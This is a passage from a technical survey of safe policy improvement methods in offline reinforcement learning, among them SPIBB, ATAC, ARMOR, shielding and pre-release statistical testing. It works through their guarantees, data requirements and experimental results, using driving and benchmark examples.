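SPIBB cannot improve on a deterministic formula using only that formula's log. Every action except the formula's own has a count of zero, so the algorithm copies the formula. The engineer could add small random variations to the formula's acceleration while collecting data. The guarantee would then be relative to the randomised controller, which may be slightly worse than the original.

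### A variant without the proof

The last column of the table shows a variant that is allowed to lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It stops choosing hard braking, which looks bad, and raises the estimated value of the decision to 3.2.

The variant loses the guarantee because the estimate for hard braking rests on four examples, which may all look wasteful if none happened to prevent a crash. If hard braking is really worth 10, the baseline's decision is worth 3.5 and SPIBB's 3.9, but the variant's is still worth 3.2, which is less than the baseline's.

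Even so, the variant was safer than SPIBB in Laroche and colleagues' experiments and performed better in most of them. A competent baseline tends to take good actions often and bad ones rarely, so cutting a rare action that looks bad is usually right. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy instead, this pattern disappeared and SPIBB did slightly better than the variant. The exceptions matter more for a car, because emergency manoeuvres are rare and valuable.

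### Tests on small problems

The first test was a 5×5 grid in which an agent moves from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing a new log, training a policy with every algorithm and computing each policy's expected return. They reported the mean and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average over the worst 1% of training runs. Because runs are ranked by expected return, a policy with a good expected return and an occasional disastrous episode would still score well.

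They compared SPIBB with four other methods:

- Basic reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the estimated model and ignores uncertainty. It beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large log still contained only one or two examples of them.
- A robust method maximises the worst-case return, rather than the worst-case gain over the baseline. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. Its 1%-CVaR was too low to appear on the graph.
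- Reward-adjusted learning (RaMDP) subtracts a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each reward. With $\kappa = 0.003$ it tied for the best mean, but it had catastrophic runs on small logs. At 0.004 it avoided the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like basic learning. The theory behind the method would have set $\kappa$ at about 100.
- High-confidence policy improvement accepts a candidate only if it passes a statistical test on held-out data. It was nearly safe but remained well short of the optimum.

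The SPIBB variant had one of the two best means, and its 1%-CVaR stayed above the baseline. The original algorithm did slightly worse, and fell just below the baseline when the threshold was low and the log had only ten trajectories. With a threshold of 20, both were safe and came close to the optimum on large logs.

The Random MDPs benchmark generates a new problem for each repetition, because a single grid could favour one method by accident. Each problem has 50 states, 4 actions, and 4 possible next states for each action. The only reward is at the state hardest to reach. The experimenter also sets the baseline's quality, between 10% and 90% of the way from a uniformly random policy to the optimal one.

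Against the weakest baselines, basic learning and RaMDP did best, both on average and in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. Against the strongest baselines, only the two SPIBB algorithms qualified as safe. "Safe" is approximate here, because Laroche and colleagues still consider a loss of half the distance between baseline and optimum a good result, and note that the theorem permits it. For a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal performance, that loss is 5% of the range.

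The case for SPIBB is strongest when the existing controller is already good, which is also when replacing it risks the largest drop in performance.

### Continuous states

Exact counts are useless for a real car, which never visits precisely the same speed and gap twice. SPIBB-DQN replaces them with pseudo-counts. For a given state and action, each recorded use of the same action adds $\max(0, 1-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two states. A neural network then learns action values from the log. The standard algorithm, DQN, assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest estimate. SPIBB-DQN assumes instead that the next decision follows the SPIBB rule, so the target for a recorded transition is

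$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'\ \text{rare}} b(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')+\gamma\Big(\sum_{a'\ \text{not rare}} b(a'\mid s')\Big)\max_{a'\ \text{not rare}}Q(s',a').$$

An overestimate for a rare action can therefore enter the target only with the small weight that the baseline gives that action.

Laroche and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts, scored from −1 to 10 by how close it lands to a target. Over 300 runs per setting, ordinary DQN did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs averaged the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at thresholds of 1 or more, and a higher average over the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

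The theorem covers only finite problems with true counts. Distance is also a questionable measure of similarity in driving, because a collision may be avoidable in one state and unavoidable in another a metre away.

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities. An engineer has them if the baseline is a formula, but not if the log records human drivers or plant operators. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate each probability as the fraction of visits to the state in which the action occurred. They prove that the guarantee still holds relative to the true baseline, with a failure probability of $\delta + 2\delta'$ and a tolerance larger by

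$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $\delta'$ covers errors in the estimated baseline. No choice of threshold reduces this term. If one did, an engineer could take an empty log, assume that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy.

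On the Random MDPs benchmark, with strong baselines and 250,000 repetitions, SPIBB performed slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. On small datasets, its worst runs were worse with the estimated baseline, but this difference had nearly disappeared by about 100 trajectories.

The helicopter test is harder because a network has to learn the baseline from examples. The table shows scores over 1,000 logs of each size. The "1% level" is the score that the worst 1% of runs fell below. Soft-SPIBB is a version of SPIBB that limits the total departure from the baseline in each state, weighted by uncertainty. Later researchers found a flaw in its safety proof.

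| Method | Mean, 3,000 transitions | 1% level | Mean, 10,000 transitions | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Estimated baseline | 1.47 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| RaMDP | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
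| Double DQN | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB beat the true baseline in 97% of runs, despite having only an estimate of it. With 3,000, it did so in 58%, so about four in ten policies were worse than the controller they were meant to replace. The estimated baseline that SPIBB falls back on performs well below the true one.

RaMDP did much better here than in the earlier helicopter experiments, where Laroche and colleagues could not get it near the baseline. They tried penalties only up to $\kappa = 0.1$, while Simão and colleagues used 1 and 1.75, so poor tuning probably explains part of the earlier failure. But an engineer who has only logged data can't tell which penalty is right, and even with the better penalty, 1% of runs scored below 0.23.

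### Relative pessimism

Counting is awkward with cameras or dozens of sensors. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to the idea of a worst-case gain, but take the worst case over value functions instead of models. Their method, ATAC, rests on the performance-difference identity with the two policies exchanged:

$$J(\pi)-J(b)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim b}\big[Q_\pi(s,\pi)-Q_\pi(s,a)\big],$$

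where $Q_\pi(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q_\pi$ over the new policy's actions. The average is now over states and actions in the baseline's log. The catch is that $Q_\pi$ is the action value of the *new* policy, which the log may not determine.

ATAC therefore trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the critic, is a candidate value function $f$, which training pushes towards whichever function makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline while still fitting the data. For a given policy, the critic minimises

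$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]}_{\text{estimated gain}}\;+\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathcal E(\pi,f)}_{\text{misfit}}.$$

The misfit $\mathcal E$ is the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the value it should have, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under $\pi$. The policy then maximises the estimated gain under that critic. A smaller $\beta$ makes the method more pessimistic. At $\beta = 0$ the rewards have no effect on the critic, and the policy imitates the baseline.

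Cheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the resulting policy is at least as good as the baseline for *every* $\beta\ge 0$. The true $Q_\pi$ has zero misfit, so the minimum of the critic's objective is at most the true gain (scaled by $1-\gamma$), and so is the estimated gain. The baseline's estimated gain over itself is zero under any critic, so the maximum estimated gain is at least zero. The policy that attains this maximum therefore has a true gain of at least zero.

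This is useful because choosing settings without trial runs is one of the hardest parts of learning from a log. If every setting is safe, an engineer can start at $\beta=0$ and raise it gradually, testing each policy in use. In one experiment on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, ATAC beat the baseline for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. A version that was pessimistic about the return rather than the gain worked only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

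With finite data the claim is weaker, because the policy may fall short of the baseline by an amount that includes a term proportional to $\beta/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. $\beta$ must therefore not be too large relative to $N$. The theorem also assumes that the critic can represent the true value function, that the policy network can represent the baseline, and that training finds a near-optimal policy. The practical version uses a standard gradient method, which is not guaranteed to find such a policy when training neural networks.

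The results on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot logs, show how much the assumptions matter. On all 12 locomotion logs, ATAC's median score over ten training runs was higher than that of the policy that produced the data. On the medium-quality Hopper log, ATAC scored 85.6 and the original policy scored 44.2. On eight logs of a robot hand, recorded from human demonstrations or partly from imitations of them, ATAC scored lower than the recorded behaviour every time. In one task the demonstrations scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy network could not represent the people's behaviour. None of the other methods improved on those demonstrations either.

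An engineer whose existing controller is a formula can check this assumption by testing whether the network reproduces the formula's actions. *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same relative pessimism to policies whose action is the solution of an optimisation problem, as in model predictive control. Such a policy may represent an existing controller of that kind more easily than a general network.

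### A baseline that did not produce the log

ATAC's guarantee is relative to the policy that produced the data, but a company with years of records from human drivers may want to improve a formula that has never run in those cars. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) covers this case with a method named ARMOR. Like Petrik and colleagues' method, ARMOR maximizes the worst-case gain over the baseline across all plausible models, but its models are neural networks. A model counts as plausible if its fit to the log is within $\alpha$ of the best fit. If $\alpha$ is large enough to include the true system, the learned policy is at least as good as the chosen baseline, even if the log doesn't cover the baseline's behaviour.

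The method can guarantee that it does no worse than the baseline, even when the data doesn't cover the baseline's actions, because it can always copy the baseline. For example, in a certain corridor, going left earns 0.1 and going right earns 1. The log contains only trips to the left, and the baseline always goes right. Some plausible models have a large reward on the right, and in those models any policy that goes left loses to the baseline. The only way to avoid a loss in every plausible model is to go right as well.

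Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 D4RL logs, with a near-expert baseline whose actions were mostly unlike the logged ones. The learned policy added a correction to the baseline's action. It was no worse than the baseline on all 14 logs and strictly better on five. Here "no worse" means only that the confidence intervals overlapped, a test that noisier results would pass more easily. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if training does not find a sufficiently bad model, which is hard to check in a large network.

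The worst-case objective also can't guarantee any gain if the baseline is the optimal policy for even one plausible model, because no policy can beat it in that model. This limit affects many engineers. A linear-quadratic regulator, for example, is optimal for its own linear model, so the method can't guarantee an improvement over it until the data rule that model out. For the same reason, running ARMOR a second time on its own output achieves nothing.

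### Adding a safety threshold

All these methods fall back on the baseline where data are scarce, so they also copy its dangerous actions there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield to SPIBB. The shield removes actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. The engineer must specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible, and the method estimates the transition probabilities from the log.

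The first step is to put an interval around each transition probability, with a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

on either side of the estimate. Here $\delta_T$ is the total failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions, so that all the intervals are correct together with the required confidence. Transitions that the map rules out keep a probability of exactly zero.

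The second step computes, for each state and action, the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. This calculation uses the worst-case probabilities within the intervals and assumes the system chooses the safest actions from then on. The shield allows an action only if the result is above $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the safety threshold. If no action in a state qualifies, the algorithm keeps the safest one and any others close to it, but the guarantee no longer applies.

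The third step removes the forbidden actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then runs as before with this shielded baseline. In the four-action example, suppose the shield forbids speeding up, which has probability 0.2. Splitting that among the other three actions raises hard braking from 0.1 to 0.167. Because hard braking is still rare in the data, SPIBB keeps it at 0.167 and gives the remaining 0.833 to holding speed. The shield has therefore raised the probability of an action that has only four examples in the data, which plain SPIBB never does.

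The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta_{\mathbb I}$ (where $\delta_{\mathbb I}$ is the total confidence allowance for the intervals), every allowed action meets the threshold in the true system. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the policy's overall risk, because it assumes that the safest actions follow, which the learned policy need not take, and it ignores risks already run. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield could allow an action with almost a 20% chance of immediate failure if the system could be kept completely safe afterwards. A policy that took ten such actions in a row would survive about 11% of the time.

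The performance guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline, which can collect less reward than the original baseline if the shield removes high-reward actions.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four problems. They used $\theta = 0.2$ for three of them: Random MDPs with added traps, a boat near a waterfall, and a slippery 8×8 grid with holes. They used $\theta = 0.01$ for the fourth, a simplified Pacman game with 117,649 states. They also applied the shield to DUIPI, a method that penalises actions with uncertain values.

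The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large logs, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. The shield generally improved the 1%-CVaR more than the mean. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On the slippery grid, shielded policies almost never had a negative return, although with little data they avoided the holes without reaching the goal. On the Random MDPs, the shielded policies and the shielded baseline started slightly below zero, because many actions there carry some risk of a trap.

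The comparison isn't quite even, because the shield uses information that plain SPIBB does not have. If the map shows that an action can lead only to safe states, the shield can allow it with hardly any data. If the map shows that a dangerous outcome is possible, the shield has to rely on the intervals, which are wide. In a Random MDP with 800 possible transitions and a total failure probability of 0.1, trying an action 100 times gives a margin of ±0.22 on each estimated transition probability.

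The threshold is also hard to set. Galesloot and colleagues used the same threshold for all log sizes, and in some problems the shielded baseline got worse with more data, because the intervals narrowed and the shield allowed more of the original baseline's actions. A stricter threshold would prevent this on large logs, but on small ones it might leave some states with no allowed action.

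## How much data the guarantee needs

SPIBB changes an action's probability only if the log contains at least $N_\wedge$ examples of that action in that state. An engineer can solve the theorem for the threshold that a particular tolerance requires. For a small problem with 50 states, this threshold is about 56 million examples.

### Where the bound comes from

The estimated gain is unknown until the algorithm has run. Without it, the theorem allows a loss of

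$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}.$$

The square root is the $\varepsilon$ from the earlier statement of the theorem. It limits the error in the estimated probabilities of the next state, summed over all next states. This sum is twice the largest error in the probability of any *set* of next states, so the bound has to hold for all $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ such sets. It also has to hold for every state-action pair at once, which adds the factor $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for errors in the estimated rewards.

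In Laroche and colleagues' proof, model error can change the estimated value of one step by up to $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ through the reward and by the same amount through the next state. These errors add up over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a policy's estimated return can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The estimate may be too high for the new policy and too low for the baseline, so the error in the difference between them can be twice as large, which gives the 4 in the formula.

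The proof treats rare actions as part of the environment, so one step in the proof can cover many real ones. This is why the allowance for the reward is based on $V_{\max}$, even though one real step usually earns much less. Laroche and colleagues suspect that half the bound would be enough, which would cut the data needed by a factor of four, but they have not proved it.

### A worked example

Take 50 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, a maximum value of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$. The logarithm comes to 43.6, and solving for the threshold gives

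$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\times 43.6 \approx 56\text{ million}.$$

An engineer could also optimise in the estimated model without falling back on a baseline. The corresponding condition has 8 in place of 32 and requires about 14 million examples, but it applies to every state-action pair, including those the baseline avoids. With 200 pairs, the log would need at least 2.8 billion transitions.

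SPIBB needs 56 million samples per action only in states where it changes the fallback policy. It moves probability only between actions that each have that many samples, so such a state needs at least two of them, or 112 million samples in total. A controller that acts ten times a second would have to spend 130 days in that one state to collect them.

Increasing confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the threshold by only 9%. Halving the tolerance quadruples the threshold, and moving from $\gamma = 0.95$ to 0.99 multiplies it by 25, to 1.4 billion, even if the maximum value stays at 1.

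### What is left when the threshold is tuned

The experiments used thresholds of around 10. With the numbers above, a threshold of 10 gives an allowed loss of 236, even though returns lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the estimated gain, which is at most 1, still leaves a loss of at least 235. The allowed loss drops below 1 only at a threshold of about 560,000.

At a threshold of 10, $\varepsilon$ is 2.95, but the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions can never exceed 2. Every possible set of transition probabilities for that action is therefore within the error bound, so the theorem gives no stronger guarantee for it than for an action with no data.

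The remaining evidence is experimental and covers only the problems tested. The researchers also chose their thresholds by running the resulting policies in the true environment, which an engineer with only a log cannot do.

Laroche and colleagues also loosened or dropped the guarantees of other methods in their experiments. For high-confidence policy improvement, which tests a candidate on held-out data, they got the best compromise at a failure probability of 0.9. The robust method's safety test rejected every policy learned from fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so the researchers reported its results without the test.

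Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, calculated the allowed loss for the thresholds in their experiments. In a taxi problem it was about 2,895. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors it was about 41 at a threshold of 200, and about 19 at a threshold of 1,000. If each win adds one point and each loss subtracts one, the best and worst possible scores in that game differ by 40. Some learned policies did worse than the original one, and all of these losses were within the allowance, but such a large allowance is hard to exceed.

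### The flaw in Soft-SPIBB

SPIBB forbids any change to an action with 9 examples and allows any change at 10. Nadjahi and colleagues designed Soft-SPIBB to make better use of the same log by giving each state a budget $c$ for changes:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-b(a\mid s)\big| \le c,$$

where the error bound $e(s,a)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. In the four-action driving example, leaving out the constant, moving 0.1 of probability from gentle braking (16 examples) to holding speed (12 examples) uses 0.054 of the budget. Moving it from hard braking (4 examples) uses 0.079.

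Their main safety theorem assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. For some constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$, every state and action must satisfy

$$\sum_{s',a'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(a'\mid s')\,e(s',a') \;\le\; \kappa\, e(s,a).$$

The left side is the average error bound one step later. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that for every discount factor between 0 and 1 there is a problem that breaks this assumption.

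Their counterexample has a starting state with a single action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. If the log contains $N$ visits to the starting state and they split evenly, each final state has $N/n$ visits, so its error bound is $\sqrt n$ times the starting state's. An uneven split makes the average bound over the final states even larger, by Jensen's inequality. The assumption therefore fails whenever $\sqrt n > 1/\gamma$.

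Two final states are enough to violate the assumption for any $\gamma$ above 0.707. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the average error bound grows by a factor of at least 1.41, but the assumption allows less than 1.05. The assumption can fail in a similar way wherever an action leads to several states that appear in the log only as results of that action.

Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on the Random MDPs benchmark, which uses a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

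This removes the proof but doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB produces bad policies. Soft-SPIBB did better in Scholl and colleagues' experiments than the original SPIBB, which still has a proof. However, the best-performing settings had $\delta = 1$, which means a confidence level of zero.

### A repaired version

Nadjahi and colleagues gave a second theorem that avoids the faulty assumption. It requires the new policy to have a non-negative estimated advantage over the baseline in every state, which Soft-SPIBB ensures only if it stops after one round of improvement.

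Scholl and colleagues found a gap in this proof too. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, which is about averages of independent quantities, to action values calculated from the estimated model, and they knew of no way to apply it to such values. The same gap affects the bound that gave an error of half $V_{\max}$ for 100 tries of each action.

Their repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, uses a simpler estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$, the average return that the log shows after action $a$ in state $s$. It keeps the budget and adds the constraint

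$$\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s) \ge \sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,b(a\mid s)\quad\text{for all } s.$$

If the recorded returns for each state-action pair are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V_\pi(s) \ge V_b(s) - \frac{c\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for all } s,$$

where $G_{\max}$ bounds the size of any single return. The proof starts from the performance-difference identity and splits the baseline's true action values into $\hat Q$ and an error. The added constraint makes the contribution of $\hat Q$ non-negative at every step. The budget limits the contribution of the error to $c\,G_{\max}$ per step, and the discounted steps sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

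This theorem needs only one average per state-action pair, so the $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ disappears and the error bound is

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}.$$

In the 50-state example with $G_{\max} = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 0.005. Moving all the probability from one action to another takes about 2.9 million examples of each action at that budget. Moving a tenth of it takes about 29,000, because the data needed grow with the square of the change. Guaranteeing a small change to a baseline therefore takes much less data than guaranteeing a replacement.

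The returns must be independent, but two that start a few steps apart in the same episode share most of their rewards, so an engineer may be able to count only one visit per episode.

### Measurements on Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues measured how much data these guarantees need on Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall. The river is a 5×5 grid. The reward rises as the boat nears the waterfall, but a boat that goes over starts again at the far end of the river. The five actions are to drift, hold back, paddle back hard, move left, or move right. The current is stronger near one bank, and the turbulence is stronger near the other.

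In the middle of the river, at position (2, 2), the current carries the boat forward by 1.2 squares and the turbulence adds a random shift of up to 2.3 in either direction. A boat that drifts from there has a 22% chance of going over, which paddling back hard reduces to zero. The baseline steers to the middle and paddles back, but it takes some random actions so that the log contains alternatives. With 10% random actions, its expected return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 43.1 for the best possible one.

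To test the guarantees, they raised the share of random actions to 20%, which lowered the baseline's return to 29.5. They set the repaired algorithm's budget at 0.01, so the theorem allowed a loss of 8 and guaranteed a return of 21.5. One version used the Hoeffding bound above, and another used an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which gives tighter bounds when the recorded returns vary little.

They also tested DUIPI, which bases its penalty on an estimate of each action value's variance. Its bound is approximate because it assumes that estimation errors are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them. The table gives the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

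| Steps in the log | Repaired, Hoeffding | Repaired, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run. But the repaired algorithm's guarantee of 21.5 is barely better than steering at random. Even with a guarantee this weak, the algorithm needs hundreds of thousands of steps to gain more than a point or two on a river with 25 squares. Halving the budget raises the guarantee to 25.5 but lowers the results at a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2.

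DUIPI's bound reaches the baseline's performance at 100,000 steps and is well above it at 500,000, so it is the only useful guarantee in the table. With up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI just reproduces the baseline without its random actions.

Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of this test because its theorem would require a threshold of about 2.1 million for the same allowed loss. (They give 1.83 million, but that figure matches a failure probability of 0.95 instead of the intended 0.05.) When they ignored the theorem and tuned the threshold for performance, the best value was 7.

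### Splitting transitions into two-way choices

In the 50-state example, the term $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ makes up about four fifths of the logarithm, and its share grows with the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by rewriting each transition as a chain of two-way choices.

Suppose an action occurs 100 times in the log and leads to state A 50 times, to B 30 times and to C 20 times. The first choice is between A and "not A", with an estimated probability of 0.5 for each. The second is between B and C, with estimates of 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated probability of reaching B is then $0.5\times 0.6 = 0.3$, which matches its frequency in the log. The extra states between the choices add no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its return. The chains are used only in the proof, and the engineer runs ordinary SPIBB.

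Each action now has at most two outcomes, so $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ becomes $2^2$. The price is a larger number of states, up to $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$, but this number appears only inside the logarithm:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{8|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta}.$$

A second version is tighter still. It calculates the error of each two-way choice from a beta distribution, assuming all probabilities were equally likely before the data came in. This table uses the same settings as the worked example.

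| Examples needed per state-action pair | 50 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimisation (all pairs) | 14 million | 226 million |
| SPIBB, original bound | 56 million | 903 million |
| SPIBB, two-way choices | 20 million | 28 million |
| SPIBB, two-way choices with beta distribution | 15 million | 22 million |

One step in the proof should be checked before anyone relies on these figures. Later choices in a chain have fewer examples than the first (50 rather than 100 in the example above). The proof handles this by treating the extra states as part of the environment, like SPIBB's rare actions. But an action combined with the rest of its chain can again end in many different states, and the proof seems to count only two.

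Wienhöft and colleagues call the required numbers infeasible in practice. For their experiments, they therefore took a tuned threshold, calculated the loss the original theorem allows there, and found the lower thresholds at which their own theorems allow the same loss. They ran SPIBB 1,000 times with each threshold on the 5×5 grid, Wet Chicken and a resource-gathering problem with 376 states.

On the grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as the original needed. On all three problems, the saving in data roughly matched the reduction in the threshold. This shows that a lower threshold lets SPIBB improve sooner. The results are weaker evidence about the guarantee, because the allowed loss was already too large to be useful, and an engineer who tunes the threshold could have chosen the lower one anyway.

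### Using known structure

In 2025, Engelen and colleagues still described the beta version as the best known bound, and in 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still used SPIBB with a user-specified threshold. The larger reductions in the data needed since 2023 have come from giving the algorithm more information about the system.

One of Engelen and colleagues' methods pools data between state-action pairs whose outcomes have the same probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square, so every move provides data on it. If 100 pairs share their probabilities, a requirement of 15 million examples per pair falls to an average of 150,000. The engineer needs to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

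Their other practical method removes actions that can't be worth taking. It uses a map of the possible transitions to calculate the best and worst return that could follow each action, whatever the transition probabilities are. If an action's best possible return is lower than another action's worst possible return in the same state, the algorithm drops it without needing any data on it. A more exact version of this test was too slow, with one solver taking six hours to decide about a single state-action pair.

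Over 1,024 repetitions on each of five problems, pooling reduced the data needed more than 100-fold on the grid and in rock-paper-scissors. Removing actions gave a similar reduction in the taxi problem. Neither method helped on every problem, because some had no shared probabilities and others had no actions to remove.

In three of the problems, pooling also made the worst policies fall further below the original one than they did with plain SPIBB, because an unlucky estimate affects every state that shares it. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect and kept the saving in data. In a car, the engineer might pool data on how the brakes respond at different gaps, but if a wet road changes that response, the pooled estimate will be wrong at every gap.

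## Testing a new policy against the baseline before release

The learning guarantees so far depend on how a method builds its policy, and most need far more data than an engineer has. A test before release works for any policy, including one produced by a count-based method whose own bound is too loose to use.

### Split, propose and test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave the standard procedure. The engineer chooses a performance floor, normally the baseline's return, and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then has four steps:

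1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return, at confidence $1-\delta$.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or above the floor. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The search in step 2 chooses the policy to test in step 3. For each candidate policy, the algorithm predicts the lower bound that the test will produce, given the number of episodes in the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

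With a small training set, the search tends to find policies that look excellent by luck and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by searching only mixtures of the new policy, with weight $\alpha$, and the baseline, with weight $1-\alpha$. They choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation on the training set. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, using mixtures with their strictest bound cut the data needed for an improvement from 900 episodes to 400.

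The test uses logged rewards, although researchers have also built tests of this kind on human preferences, which a later section covers.

### Why the test data must be untouched

The test passes a given bad policy with probability at most $\delta$, provided the engineer chose that policy without looking at the test data. If the engineer tries two policies on the same data and releases whichever passes, the probability of releasing a bad one can be $2\delta$. A search through thousands of policies has the same problem on a larger scale, because it favours policies that happen to score better on the test data than they would in use.

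Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, simulated a case where the baseline was already the best policy available. Releasing the policy with the highest estimated gain, without a separate test, replaced the baseline with a worse policy more than 80% of the time. Every method that tested its choice on held-out data kept this error rate below the chosen limit.

An engineer whose candidate fails will probably try another. Over $k$ rounds, the probability of passing at least one bad policy can reach $k\delta$. (The original paper gave $2\delta$, which Thomas (2017) corrected in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.) Ten rounds at 5% could raise that probability to 50%. Running each round at 0.5% restores the overall 5%, but under a normal approximation it takes about two and a half times as much data to keep the same margin. If the engineer has used the test episodes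 to design the next candidate, the stricter level doesn't help, and that candidate needs fresh episodes.

Some cases allow less conservative corrections. Cho and colleagues test several candidates at once with a joint confidence bound that uses the correlation between similar policies' errors. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad policies among those that pass, which is a weaker guarantee. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which let an engineer check the result after every new batch of data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the intervals in a confidence sequence contain the true value at every sample size, so the engineer can stop as soon as the lower bound is high enough.

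### Importance weights

The test episodes come from the baseline, but the engineer needs the candidate's return. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each episode a weight,

$$w = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is how much more likely the candidate $\pi$ was than the baseline $b$ to choose the recorded actions. The average of weight times return is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, as long as the baseline sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take.

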